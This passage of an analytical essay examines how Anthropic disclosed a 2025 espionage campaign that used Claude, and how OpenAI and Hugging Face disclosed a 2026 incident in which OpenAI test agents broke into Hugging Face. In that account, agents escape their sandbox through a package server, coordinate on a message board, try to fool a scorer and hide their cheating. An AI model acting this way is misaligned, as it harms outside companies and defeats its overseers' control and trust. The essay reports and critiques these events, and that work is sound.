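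This admission is the most useful part of the report for judging how autonomous the operation was, and Anthropic deserves credit for putting it in the executive summary. But Anthropic toned it down in the blog post, writing that Claude "didn't always work perfectly" and "occasionally hallucinated credentials". Graham returned to the stronger wording in his written testimony, saying that the models "frequently hallucinated".

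Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. On November 14 it changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which could be a thousand times slower. It said at the foot of the post that it had "corrected an error", which is more candid than OpenAI's "clarification" of the Mixpanel notice a month later. The full report still refers to "physically impossible request rates". Those rates are impossible for a person at a keyboard, but any ordinary script can make several requests a second.

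Klein and Graham both offered a better measure when they said that one operator with Claude did the work of about ten people. Graham called this a preliminary estimate, and Anthropic has not shown how it arrived at it either. But readers can at least see from it how much Claude helped the hackers, and that a human operator was still involved. "You still need a human operator", Klein told CyberScoop. "That's why we said it's not fully automatic or fully agentic."

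Some researchers doubted that Claude could have done so much. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else gets flattery, refusals and "acid trips", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). This objection looks weaker now, because during 2026 several labs' models got into real organizations' systems in tests that involved no human attacker. But those incidents don't show what share of the work Claude did in September 2025, so Easterly's question is still open.

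Ars Technica also asked what use the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether hackers using more traditional methods would have done better. They might have succeeded against a larger share of their targets, but if an attempt takes only a few minutes of the operator's attention, three to five successes out of thirty may be a very good result for the effort.

### What headlines and lawmakers made of it

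Journalists had to choose whether to make the hackers or the AI the subject of the sentence. The Wall Street Journal's news story, *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025), had a good headline that presented the hackers as the actors, the AI as their tool, and automation as the new development. Eleven days later, the newspaper published Turkel's *The First Large-Scale Cyberattack by AI* (2025). Someone who read only that headline would not know that hackers were involved, although Turkel mentioned a state-backed group in his first sentence.

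A headline could name both the hackers and the AI, as TechRepublic's *Anthropic* (2025) did with "Anthropic: China-Based Hackers Used Claude to Automate Global Cyberattack". The line below it was worse, because saying that the hackers had "hijacked" Claude suggests they had taken it away from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) could leave readers thinking that the AI was Chinese. The most careful wording came from politicians, in the House Committee on Homeland Security's press release *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), which called the event an "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous PRC Cyber Operation" (PRC is the People's Republic of China). The phrase is clumsy, but its six words cover the hackers, the AI and the limits of the AI's autonomy.

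Anthropic's word "disrupting" also led to misleading coverage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says it has foiled the first-ever AI-orchestrated cyber attack* changed it to "foiled", and heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* said the attack "was prevented". But the hackers had already stolen data from some of the victims, and Anthropic found evidence that they had passed their access on to other teams for longer operations. Banning the hackers' accounts cut off their access to Claude but could not remove anyone from a victim's network, so the compromise may have continued there until the victims ended it themselves.

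Other details changed as people retold the story:

- Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) described the attack as "fully automated", which Anthropic had not claimed.
- CyberScoop, in an article that was otherwise careful about the human role, opened by saying that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organizations. That was roughly the number of targets.
- Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, wrote of "approximately 30 US targets". Anthropic had called the targets global, and Graham's written testimony describes them as foreign governments and global companies.
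- Malpedia's *GTG-1002*, an entry in a reference database under Anthropic's label for the group, has the campaign lasting 18 months. That is hard to square with Graham's two weeks.

Although Anthropic can't be responsible for every reporter who confuses a target with a victim, three of the four errors concern the number of victims, their countries or the start date, none of which it had published.

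At the December hearing, Magaziner called the operation an attack "against our country". Another member, Morgan Luttrell, seemed to think the hackers had got inside Claude, and asked whether they might be "sleeping inside the program now", watching Anthropic fix the problem. Graham replied that "it wasn't Anthropic itself that was infiltrated", and Luttrell apologized. Graham had said much the same in his opening statement, so the mistake is evidently easy to make. People are used to a company being the victim when its name appears in news of a cyberattack.

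### The evidence Anthropic kept private

Security professionals complained most about claims they could not check. Threat intelligence reports normally include indicators of compromise, the traces an intruder leaves, but Anthropic published none and did not name the hacking tools. One consultant called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. The article pointed out that the security company Volexity had published such details in October about another group it believed was using language models. Anthropic did not answer a reporter's request for technical information, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

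Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public", he told CyberScoop. Graham later confirmed that the recipients included other frontier labs. This answers part of the complaint, but a hospital or small manufacturer without such an agreement still had no indicators to search for.

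The lack of indicators may have done only modest practical harm to defenders. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher and one of the report's harshest critics, said that the hackers had used off-the-shelf tools that existing defenses could already detect. If he is right, few organizations needed the indicators to protect themselves. Their absence did more harm to Anthropic's credibility, because outsiders could not independently test its account.

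In November, Anthropic stated how confident it was in its accusation against China but not its grounds, and China's foreign ministry objected that there was no evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. Klein and Graham later gave some reasons. The hackers' infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, the targets fit Beijing's known interests, and the operators kept Chinese office hours, with lunch breaks and holidays. Office hours are weak evidence, because a patient impostor can keep them too. The infrastructure would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish it. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, lists only a "likely China nexus".

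Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could have built something in-house. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. Graham's simpler explanation was that American models were the best.

Several critics thought Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the report "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun had an interest of his own, since Meta had released many open models. But parts of the report do read like a sales argument. Anthropic wrote that the abilities the hackers used also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense", and mentioned that its investigators had relied on Claude.

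But Anthropic was also admitting that its safeguards had failed and that spies had used its product to get into government agencies. A company that cared only about its image could have told only the victims and the authorities. The commercial motive does not prove that Anthropic exaggerated, but it was a good reason for outsiders to want the evidence.

Anthropic was more forthcoming the following year. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes indicators of compromise for several of the groups. Security experts largely applauded the report, according to Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026). Anthropic now called the 2025 operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" and reported that every kind of hacker it had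 investigated, from state services to lone individuals, was working in the same way. AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations it described, while people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. This time, Anthropic gave no overall percentage for the AI's share of the work. As Martin noted, it also didn't disclose how much misuse it detects in total, so readers cannot tell how common such operations are.

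## The Hugging Face intrusion as described by Hugging Face and OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack the company or noticed that they were doing so, whereas in the espionage campaign of 2025, people chose the targets and approved the break-ins. The two companies explained the intrusion gradually over almost six weeks, and much of the explanation came after July.

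### What the public learned, and when

Hugging Face published first, on July 16. It wrote that an "autonomous AI agent system" had driven the intrusion from start to finish and had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It also referred to an "attacker" and an "adversary", and said it had reported the incident to law enforcement. It suggested that the unidentified model behind the agents could have been either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

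Both possibilities involve a person who wanted to break in, and the first press reports described the intrusion that way. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* described what "the attacker's agents" had done, though it added that Hugging Face had not publicly attributed the attack. Hugging Face had little reason to suspect a laboratory test, and it said openly that it did not know which model was involved. But "attacker" suggested that somebody had intended an attack, and nobody yet knew whether that was true. Hugging Face wrote "the actor" elsewhere in the notice, and using that term throughout would have left the question open.

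In its first post, five days later, OpenAI wrote that "a combination of OpenAI models" had driven the incident, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come out that month, and "an even more capable pre-release model". The company had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and use flaws in software. In OpenAI's account, the models became "hyperfocused" on solving the tasks, found a way onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and took them from its database. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hugging Face had learned only that week who was responsible.

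The post gave no dates for the attack. The Record noted that OpenAI also did not say what data the models reached, how long they had access before anyone detected them, or which software they exploited.

Reuters' sources said that OpenAI did not realize its agent was responsible until after Hugging Face's notice, at least a week after the first signs of trouble, according to extracts posted by skybrian in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked her to describe them. OpenAI's report later confirmed the main point and dated the discovery to July 20. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* changed "not until after" July 16 to "It wasn't until July 16", which made the discovery seem four days earlier than it was.

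On July 27, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, whose summary Schneier (2026) reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 of the actions the agents took from July 9 to July 13. It could now tell its customers that the agents had reached five of their datasets and some records of search queries. The datasets all appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark, CyberGym.

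Hugging Face also admitted failures of its own that had been hard to spot in its first notice. Several of its security tools had picked up signs of the intrusion, but it had not raised the alerts' priority enough for anyone to connect them, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). A setup mistake had also given an internal account far too much access. The busiest day of the attack was a Saturday, but on July 16 Hugging Face had mentioned only that an urgent alert would now reach someone within minutes "any day of the week".

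OpenAI added seven bullet points to its post on July 28. On August 5, two of its employees gave a fuller account at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. They revealed that the agents had compromised OpenAI's test infrastructure weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, observed that companies usually give such details in writing. OpenAI gave them in a talk because the organizers had asked it to speak. The video came out the next day, and Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, turned it into a written chronology. OpenAI published its own written report on August 26.

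### The order in which it happened

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but models often need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal server that fetched software packages. The server ran Artifactory, a JFrog product. The agents found that they could leave notes for one another on this server, and later that they could get out of the sandboxes through it.

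The dates below come mainly from the August report by OpenAI.

| Date (2026) | What happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–13 | Agents stuck on tasks with missing files try to get around the restrictions, then begin leaving notes for one another on the package server. | August 5 |
| May 26 | Agents use the server to reach the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices the notes and some forbidden internet access. | August 5 for the internet access; August 26 for the team |
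| June 26–27 | Agents gain administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue. | August 5 for the administrator rights; August 26 for the alert |
| July 4–6 | The server fails under the agents' activity. OpenAI finds the compromise, rebuilds the server and tells JFrog about the flaw. | August 5 |
| July 7–8 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests, and agents reach the internet again. | July 21, without dates |
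| July 9 | Agents take over an outside application that they will use as a base. | July 27 |
| July 11–13 | Agents get into Hugging Face's systems and copy data, until Hugging Face shuts them out. | July 16, with exact dates on July 27 |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. | August 5 |
| July 19 | Agents take control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. An alert leads staff to stop the ExploitGym runs. | August 5 |
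| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face find that they are investigating the same incident. | August 5 |

Hugging Face said in its first notice that the intrusion happened "over a weekend", and later said it lasted four and a half days. The two accounts are compatible because the longer period includes the time the agents spent at the outside application before they got into Hugging Face.

In August, OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight is a fair defense for the first of these signals. In one of the notes, from May, an agent asked whether any other agent had a missing protein database file, and few people would have guessed from that request that agents would break into another company two months later.

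The defense is weaker for June 27. That day, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package server to pass messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI treated this mainly as a software flaw. It blocked the flaw, removed the shared login from new runs and restarted the hacking tests on July 7. The agents were back on the internet within about a day.

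OpenAI said that the leaders in charge of incident response either did not know about the message board in early July or did not see why it mattered. But the June 27 responders had known about it, so the information did not reach the people who needed it. News accounts of the Black Hat talk made OpenAI look better. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had "cleared the message board" after the outage, suggesting that the company understood what it was clearing.

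OpenAI now monitors its models' chain of thought much more widely. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This estimate is plausible, though it is easier to design monitoring that would catch an incident after studying it.

### How OpenAI found out, and how fast it said so

OpenAI inquired on July 17 as a worried customer. It did not know that its own agents were the intruders, although it had found agents compromising its package server twelve days earlier.

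Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to the agents that were taking over its cloud systems. During the cleanup, its staff found credentials for Hugging Face among the files the agents had stored outside, and on July 20 they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

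OpenAI told the public the next day, and it deserves credit for acting that quickly. It named itself and one of its commercial products in the first paragraph of its announcement, while it still knew little about what had happened. It may not have had much choice, since Hugging Face now knew who was responsible and had the server name in its records. Even so, OpenAI could have asked Hugging Face to stay silent for a few weeks during the investigation, and it had legitimate reasons to ask, including an unpatched flaw in JFrog's software.

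Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised the collaboration that day, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But a fast disclosure is not necessarily clear, and several of the post's phrases look worse beside the August report.

### Four phrases from July 21

OpenAI titled its post *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. Readers could not tell from the title that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The two companies were working together by then, but they had been partners for one day.

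NeuronFeed's *OpenAI and Hugging Face reveal security incident during model evaluation*, a summary, told its readers that the incident happened while the companies were doing "joint evaluation work". There was no such work, and the title is the likeliest source of the mistake. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the same language when he thanked Hugging Face "for the partnership on this". Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" that underplayed the seriousness of the matter, as quoted by Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

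Heather Ceylan, the head of information security at the software company Box, thought the post also let OpenAI show off a frightening ability while appearing responsible. "The PR spin is a little too clean", she wrote, as quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* The post supports her reading. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", credited its models with "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and encouraged other defenders to apply for access to them. Gebru and Ceylan can both be right, because a company can play down its own mistakes while promoting what its product can do.

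The phrase "highly isolated environment" described what OpenAI's engineers had intended. In the same sentence, OpenAI added that models could install packages through an internal server, which was the gap in the isolation. By July 21, agents had been using that server to reach the internet, on and off, for eight weeks. A week later OpenAI wrote, more exactly, that the environment gave the models no "direct Internet access". In a later companion post, it wrote more plainly still: "For some tasks, we disable access to the internet." But a heading in the August report still places the tests "in a secure environment".

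The most misleading sentence was "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." The team had discovered the takeover of OpenAI's own cloud systems on July 19, which OpenAI later wrote was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. But the sentence directly follows an example of how the models got into Hugging Face's servers, so a reader would naturally take "this" to mean that break-in. The discovery came six days after Hugging Face had stopped the intruder and three days after it had disclosed the intrusion publicly.

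OpenAI wrote in the next sentence that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own infrastructure. But OpenAI gave no dates, so the two security teams seemed to have caught the same intruder at about the same time. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* repeated both claims, with OpenAI's discovery first. OpenAI already knew enough to write something like "On July 19 we found our models attacking our own systems, and the next day Hugging Face's answer showed us that the models had attacked its systems too, the week before."

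"Pre-release model" was the wrong term. On July 28, OpenAI explained that the model was an internal research prototype and "was never intended for public release". The company had a commercial reason to clarify this, because it was then seeking US government approval to release its most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI also wrote that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in "exploiting Hugging Face".

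The August report supports that, with one complication. On July 19, a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned release, used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to the package server. OpenAI stressed that this model was not Astra and that its later training was different. The July 28 denial remained true because it covered only Hugging Face.

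### Platform-level and account-level compromise

The agents also got into systems at companies other than Hugging Face, but OpenAI described those intrusions differently. OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion a "platform-level compromise", meaning that the agents got into the systems the company uses to run its service for everyone. Elsewhere, it said, the agents had used credentials "at the account-level", meaning that they got into one customer's account while the service itself stayed secure. OpenAI counted four such accounts on four services in the Hugging Face incident, and "a few" more in other tests.

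The agents used one of the four accounts as a relay and staging point and another to store data. They only read from the remaining two and did not use them against Hugging Face. OpenAI did not name any of the services in July. Its August report discussed two of them, naming Modal Labs, which rents out computing power, and calling the other "Organization 1".

Hugging Face had written that the agents used a sandbox on "a third-party provider's infrastructure". On July 28, Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, confirmed that the provider was Modal. He said that the agents had taken over a customer's application, which let anyone on the internet run code in it without logging in, and that "Modal's platform was not compromised in any way".

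Some reporters distinguished between Modal and its customer better than others. Seetharaman, Satter and Cai correctly wrote for Reuters that the agent had compromised "a customer at a second tech company". Axios had "second account" in its headline, but called Modal the "second company" that the agents had hacked. On July 29, Hugging Face revised its timeline to clarify that nobody had compromised Modal's infrastructure. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the company made this change "quietly".

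The correction mattered to Modal's other customers, who needed to know whether the agents could have reached their systems too. In *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, Modal wrote that the agents had stayed inside one customer's container, a sealed-off computing space, and that other customers' workloads were unaffected. Like OpenAI after the Mixpanel theft, Modal denied that anyone had breached its systems, but it also explained what had happened and how customers could avoid leaving an application open in the same way.

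An "account-level" compromise may still be serious for the account's owner. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI later confirmed, that the Modal customer was CyberGym, the project behind the ExploitGym benchmark. The agents gained full control of its container and used it as their base against Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI wrote that the models had "identified and used publicly exposed credentials", which suggests only that they found an exposed password and logged in. In August, OpenAI wrote that the model had "exploited" the application.

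OpenAI's statement that it had found no other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face intrusion was also easy to misread. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) took it to mean "no evidence of similar behavior by other models or agents", and concluded that OpenAI was presenting the intrusion as an isolated event. But the statement did not rule out smaller or less severe incidents, and OpenAI's next bullet point mentioned the accounts that models had entered in other tests. On July 20, OpenAI had also described a separate case in which a model escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

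The August report added an earlier example at Hugging Face. On May 26, agents in unrelated research found the exposed credentials of six Hugging Face users and used them to create material on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July intrusion. But in OpenAI's own terms, these were account-level intrusions, and they happened more than six weeks before the platform-level one. The public did not learn of them for three months.

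### What outsiders asked for

By July 24, OpenAI was under pressure to explain far more. Helen Toner, a former member of its board, said it should share details "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it", as quoted in Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, wanted a detailed transcript and asked whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking and how it had rationalized its actions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, posted a list of 13 points, including whether the two models had colluded. That day, OpenAI promised a technical report but didn't say when it would be released.

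Delangue praised OpenAI on July 21 but called for "radical transparency" four days later. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he asked the company to release details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense. He also asked for the agents' own records, with sensitive parts blacked out.

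| What outsiders wanted to know | When they got an answer |
|---|---|
| When the attack took place | July 27, from Hugging Face |
| What the agents reached at Hugging Face | July 27 for customers' data, from Hugging Face; August 26 for a fuller account of internal systems, from OpenAI |
| Which flawed software let the agents out | July 28, from OpenAI |
| Which models took part, and how they worked together | July 28 in part; August 26 in full |
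| When OpenAI realized that its models were responsible | August 5 in a talk; August 26 in writing |
| Which early warnings OpenAI had missed | August 5 in part; August 26 in more detail |
| What the agents wrote to themselves and one another | August 5 for a few examples; OpenAI's August report has no transcripts |
| What instructions the agents had | Not in OpenAI's August report |

The two answers of July 27 came from Hugging Face, the victim. OpenAI had a reason to wait, since it was still investigating and wanted outside experts to check its findings. Hugging Face was also investigating, but it published a 23-page reconstruction two weeks after the attack ended. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called the reconstruction extremely detailed and noted that everyone was still waiting for OpenAI to explain how the agents had got out.

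OpenAI's later report was franker than the July posts and in places more damaging than outsiders had guessed. The agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face had first mentioned "several credentials", but OpenAI listed credentials for Hugging Face's databases, internal messaging, private network and code, plus dozens of keys to other companies' services. Inside OpenAI, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to its intrusion-detection tool.

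OpenAI said in its August report that two models had taken part. In July its president, Greg Brockman, had told Fortune that the company had "mentioned two of them", which left open whether there were more. According to the report, the research prototype carried out most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol a smaller share. Some GPT-5.6 agents had also used the message board, and one had reused another agent's method of breaking into Hugging Face's servers.

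OpenAI's report still had gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it notably less technical than Hugging Face's. It included no code and quoted only one real message between agents, the May request for a missing file. Its only other example was invented. Leaving out code is easy to defend, but OpenAI had less reason to withhold the other messages, since it had already shown some of them at Black Hat. It did give about 1,300 agent transcripts to METR and Redwood Research (2026), which published an independent report on the same day.

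OpenAI also did not explain why the on-call staff let the test continue on June 27. It wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Outsiders may learn more through the courts or state governments. In the week of the report, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and others had asked it to preserve internal documents.

The most important omission may be the instructions given to the agents. OpenAI had written in July that the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, but a lab can change them. If the agents were told to stay inside the test environment, they disobeyed, but if they were told only to find a way to solve the task, more of the blame lies with OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked about the prompt.

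## What outside investigators found about the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's August report did not include the instructions its agents had received. Outside investigators summarized them, without printing them, in a report published the same day, August 26. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the instructions made clear that an agent should attack its target only through one specified weakness, and warned that it would fail the task if it used any other approach. So OpenAI had not simply told the agents to succeed by any means. The agents discussed the rule against other approaches at length and put enormous effort into getting around it. The summary does not make clear whether OpenAI also told them to stay off the internet.

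Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research and was among the outsiders who pressed OpenAI for details in July.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, starting on the evening of July 29. It then invited the investigators back on August 5 and August 15, for six days in all. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the chain of thought, and a copy of the message board, where agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI limited the scope to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the material came from July 7 or later.

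Many of the transcripts were millions of words long or close to it, too much for three people to read in six days. The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading and checked a few passages themselves. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading. They never caught it lying to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. They also couldn't run experiments on the research prototype that had done most of the hacking, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Their statements about what the agents in the transcripts were thinking therefore deserve more caution than their message counts, which rest largely on simple text searches.

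METR and Redwood took no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where the text notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." One redaction noted in the text concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the prototype. OpenAI also allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others.

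This kind of statement is worth copying because readers of a redacted document normally can't tell whether the missing parts matter. Here, someone who had seen those parts told them.

OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. In a footnote, they acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging labs from giving outsiders access, and that this had affected their judgment calls during drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions, but a few sentences in the report are probably milder than they might have been. Cotra was blunter in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which she wrote on her own behalf that week. She called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last one.

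### More agents and a different motive

About 1,200 agents communicated on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% were copies of the research prototype and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Once the attack took off, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board participated, some only briefly.

These numbers surprised people who had followed the story in July. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that hundreds of agents had attacked the company "instead of one or two agents". OpenAI had never said that only one or two agents were involved. It had mentioned two models, and a lab can run thousands of copies of one model at once, each as a separate agent. The phrase "a combination of OpenAI models" was accurate, but it gave readers almost no idea of the scale.

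The account of the motive also changed. OpenAI said in July that the models went to Hugging Face for the test answers, but the agents already had a way to get them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the full report, reports that the agents found a universal cheat within four hours.

The agents thought they couldn't use it because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached in the wrong way. Many of them had tasks that couldn't be solved by the intended route. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are unintentionally like this. Agents stuck on such tasks began working together on ways to fool the scorer, and they went to Hugging Face mainly because they hoped that records of other test runs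 would reveal how the scorer worked.

Hundreds of agents broke into another company to get around a check that OpenAI was not running. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have submitted the answers they had improperly obtained and received a perfect score.

The two motives would have looked much the same from the outside. Hugging Face's logs could show which datasets the agents had copied, but only the agents' reasoning could show why, and only OpenAI had that. The difference matters for preventing a repeat. If the agents had wanted answers, keeping the answers somewhere safer might have been enough, but that would have done little to stop agents that already had them. The earlier explanation has persisted. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, cited the investigators' report and still wrote that the agents had acted to "essentially, steal the answers".

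The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, partly because they expected the results to help the whole group and partly, it seems, because they were generally inclined to help other agents. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could partly explain why they joined. The agents also tried to conceal their cheating, apparently from the scorer rather than from people. The investigators could not rule out that this made some of the records they relied on misleading.

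The report also found that a large share of the agents on the message board, including the most important coordinators, had all stopped running at about 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, the day before Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still active. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents' control shut them down, but they don't know what. Hugging Face's defenders may have faced a much weaker opponent on the last day because of an accident at OpenAI.

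### What the investigators agreed not to examine

The July 29 agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI asked to add the last question. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its systems had been compromised, and how well it had investigated the incident and planned its repairs. The investigators also did not examine how training had produced the behavior or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

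A report with these limits can be sound about the models without covering the organization that ran them. The clearest example is the on-call staff's decision on June 27 to let the test continue. It falls within the dates in scope, but none of the seven questions covers it. The public knows about this decision only from OpenAI's own report, which the investigators did not see before publication and did not check. Someone who heard in August that OpenAI had published its findings alongside an independent investigation could easily have assumed that the investigators had confirmed them.

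Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but that their report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures." He thought it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. OpenAI did not respond to the site's request for comment.

A reader on the forum LessWrong made a harsher complaint in the comments under its copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The reader praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI for "demanding these extremely restrictive terms" while taking credit for an independent inquiry. The reader argued that METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI's goodwill because they could investigate future incidents only with its permission. The reader asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a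 plane crash, when it can legally demand evidence and publishes its own conclusions.

The two extensions are the best reply to this, because a company interested only in good publicity could have ended the investigators' work on July 31. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which made them a poor basis for judging how typical the attackers were. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI brought them back and eventually gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen because the agents had used the message board. By the last visit, it had also raised the limit on their analysis speed tenfold. The additional time let the investigators correct mistakes. Until the third visit, they believed that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was actually the name of an agent,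 and a successor that took over the name had been assigning work to hundreds of others.

But OpenAI extended the time and the data without changing the questions. That addresses the objection that there was too little evidence, though not Calvin's complaint about the subject of the inquiry.

There were also practical reasons to keep the inquiry narrow. It took four weeks from agreement to publication, while OpenAI's own investigation was still changing its understanding of events. An inquiry into managers' decisions would have needed emails, internal chat messages and interviews with people who had reason to be careful about what they said, and two AI safety nonprofits are not obviously the right organizations to conduct it. The better criticism is that OpenAI has not publicly commissioned anyone else to examine those decisions.

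The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants labs to track cases where agents misbehave and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 such incidents across the major developers. It also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. At OpenAI in August, its investigators could do neither with the prototype.

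In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which include giving a company time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is the usual practice for software flaws, known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It is harder to justify for a finding about how managers behaved, because publishing it would not help an attacker.

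### Three dismissals in October

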